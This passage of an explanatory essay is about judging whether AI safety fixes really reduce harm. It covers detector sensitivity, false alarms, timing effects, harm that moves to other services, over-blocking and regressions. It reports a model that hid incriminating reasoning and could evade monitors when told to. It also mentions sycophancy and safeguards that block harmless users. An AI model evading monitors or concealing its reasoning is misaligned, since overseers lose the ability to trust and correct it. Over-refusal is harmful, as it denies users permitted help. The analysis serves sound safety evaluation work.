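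The calculation so far compares the number of flags, but the detector may have changed too. Suppose it caught 90% of harmful conversations before the fix but only 60% afterward, with no false alarms either time. The samples would then contain about 33 harmful conversations before the fix (30 / 0.90) and 25 after it (15 / 0.60). That is a drop of a quarter, compared with the drop in flags of a half. The corrected difference has a z of only about 0.9, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in three, so the team would no longer have good evidence that the fix had any effect.

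False alarms have the opposite effect. If the detector's sensitivity had stayed the same but 10 flags in each sample had been false, the number of real cases caught would have fallen from 20 to 5, a drop of three-quarters.

A fix can easily lower a detector's sensitivity. Training against obvious flattery may leave a subtler kind that the old detector wasn't built to recognize, as Adler feared. To check for this, people can collect known failures from the model before and after the fix, without using the detector, then measure what share of each set it catches. About 30 failures from each version would usually be enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 60%.

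GPT-6 Astra is a real example of this problem. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitoring, and other tests also found it better behaved, so some of the improvement is probably real. However, without the monitor's catch rate for each model, the flag counts don't show that Astra misbehaved half as much.

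Timing can also make a useless fix look successful. Teams tend to act after an unusually bad week. If a detector normally flags about 20 conversations a week, the count will occasionally reach 30 by chance, and the next week it will probably be closer to 20 even without a fix. Changes in what users ask can have the same effect. The best remedy is to give the fix to a random share of users and compare them with everyone else in the same week, as OpenAI did when it measured sycophancy in GPT-5.

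Even a copying error can distort the comparison. Williams and colleagues first recorded GPT-5.2's rate for one fault as 74 per 100,000 replies, when it was 267.7. The error favored their own method until they found and corrected it. A team that used a mistakenly low figure like this as its baseline could conclude that a successful fix had made the fault much more common.

### Harm that moves and fixes that cause new errors

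A fix can reduce harm where a team is watching while the same people cause it elsewhere. After xAI restricted Grok's public account on X, reporters could still get sexualized pictures from Grok's other services. Suppose a public account made 1,000 abusive images a day and a private app made 200. After new restrictions, the account makes 100 and the app makes 700. The company could truthfully report a 90% fall on the account, but the total has fallen by only a third, from 1,200 to 800. Before releasing the fix, the company should decide which services it will count, including any that users are likely to move to.

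Blocking more requests doesn't prove that a safeguard prevents more harm. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. The company acknowledges that this inconveniences harmless users and lets them retry on a less capable model. To judge whether the change reduces harm, OpenAI would need to know how many blocked requests were dangerous and how often the weaker model provided the help that had been blocked.

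Other errors appear in areas the fix wasn't meant to affect. With GPT-5, OpenAI changed its safety training so that the model focuses on giving a safe answer instead of only deciding whether to refuse. GPT-5's main model handled requests about crime significantly better than GPT-4o, but it did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's reviewers considered the sexual replies low in severity. The company found these declines because it tested many categories, and it would have missed them if it had tested only the crime-related requests.

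Fixes can also have side effects for people who were content with the old system. When GPT-5 replaced earlier models in ChatGPT, many users were upset to lose a model they had grown attached to. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that companies should give several months' notice before removing a model, unless it poses a catastrophic risk. That would have been far too slow for the April update, which caused harm within days, but it is a much better rule for a model that people have relied on for more than a year.
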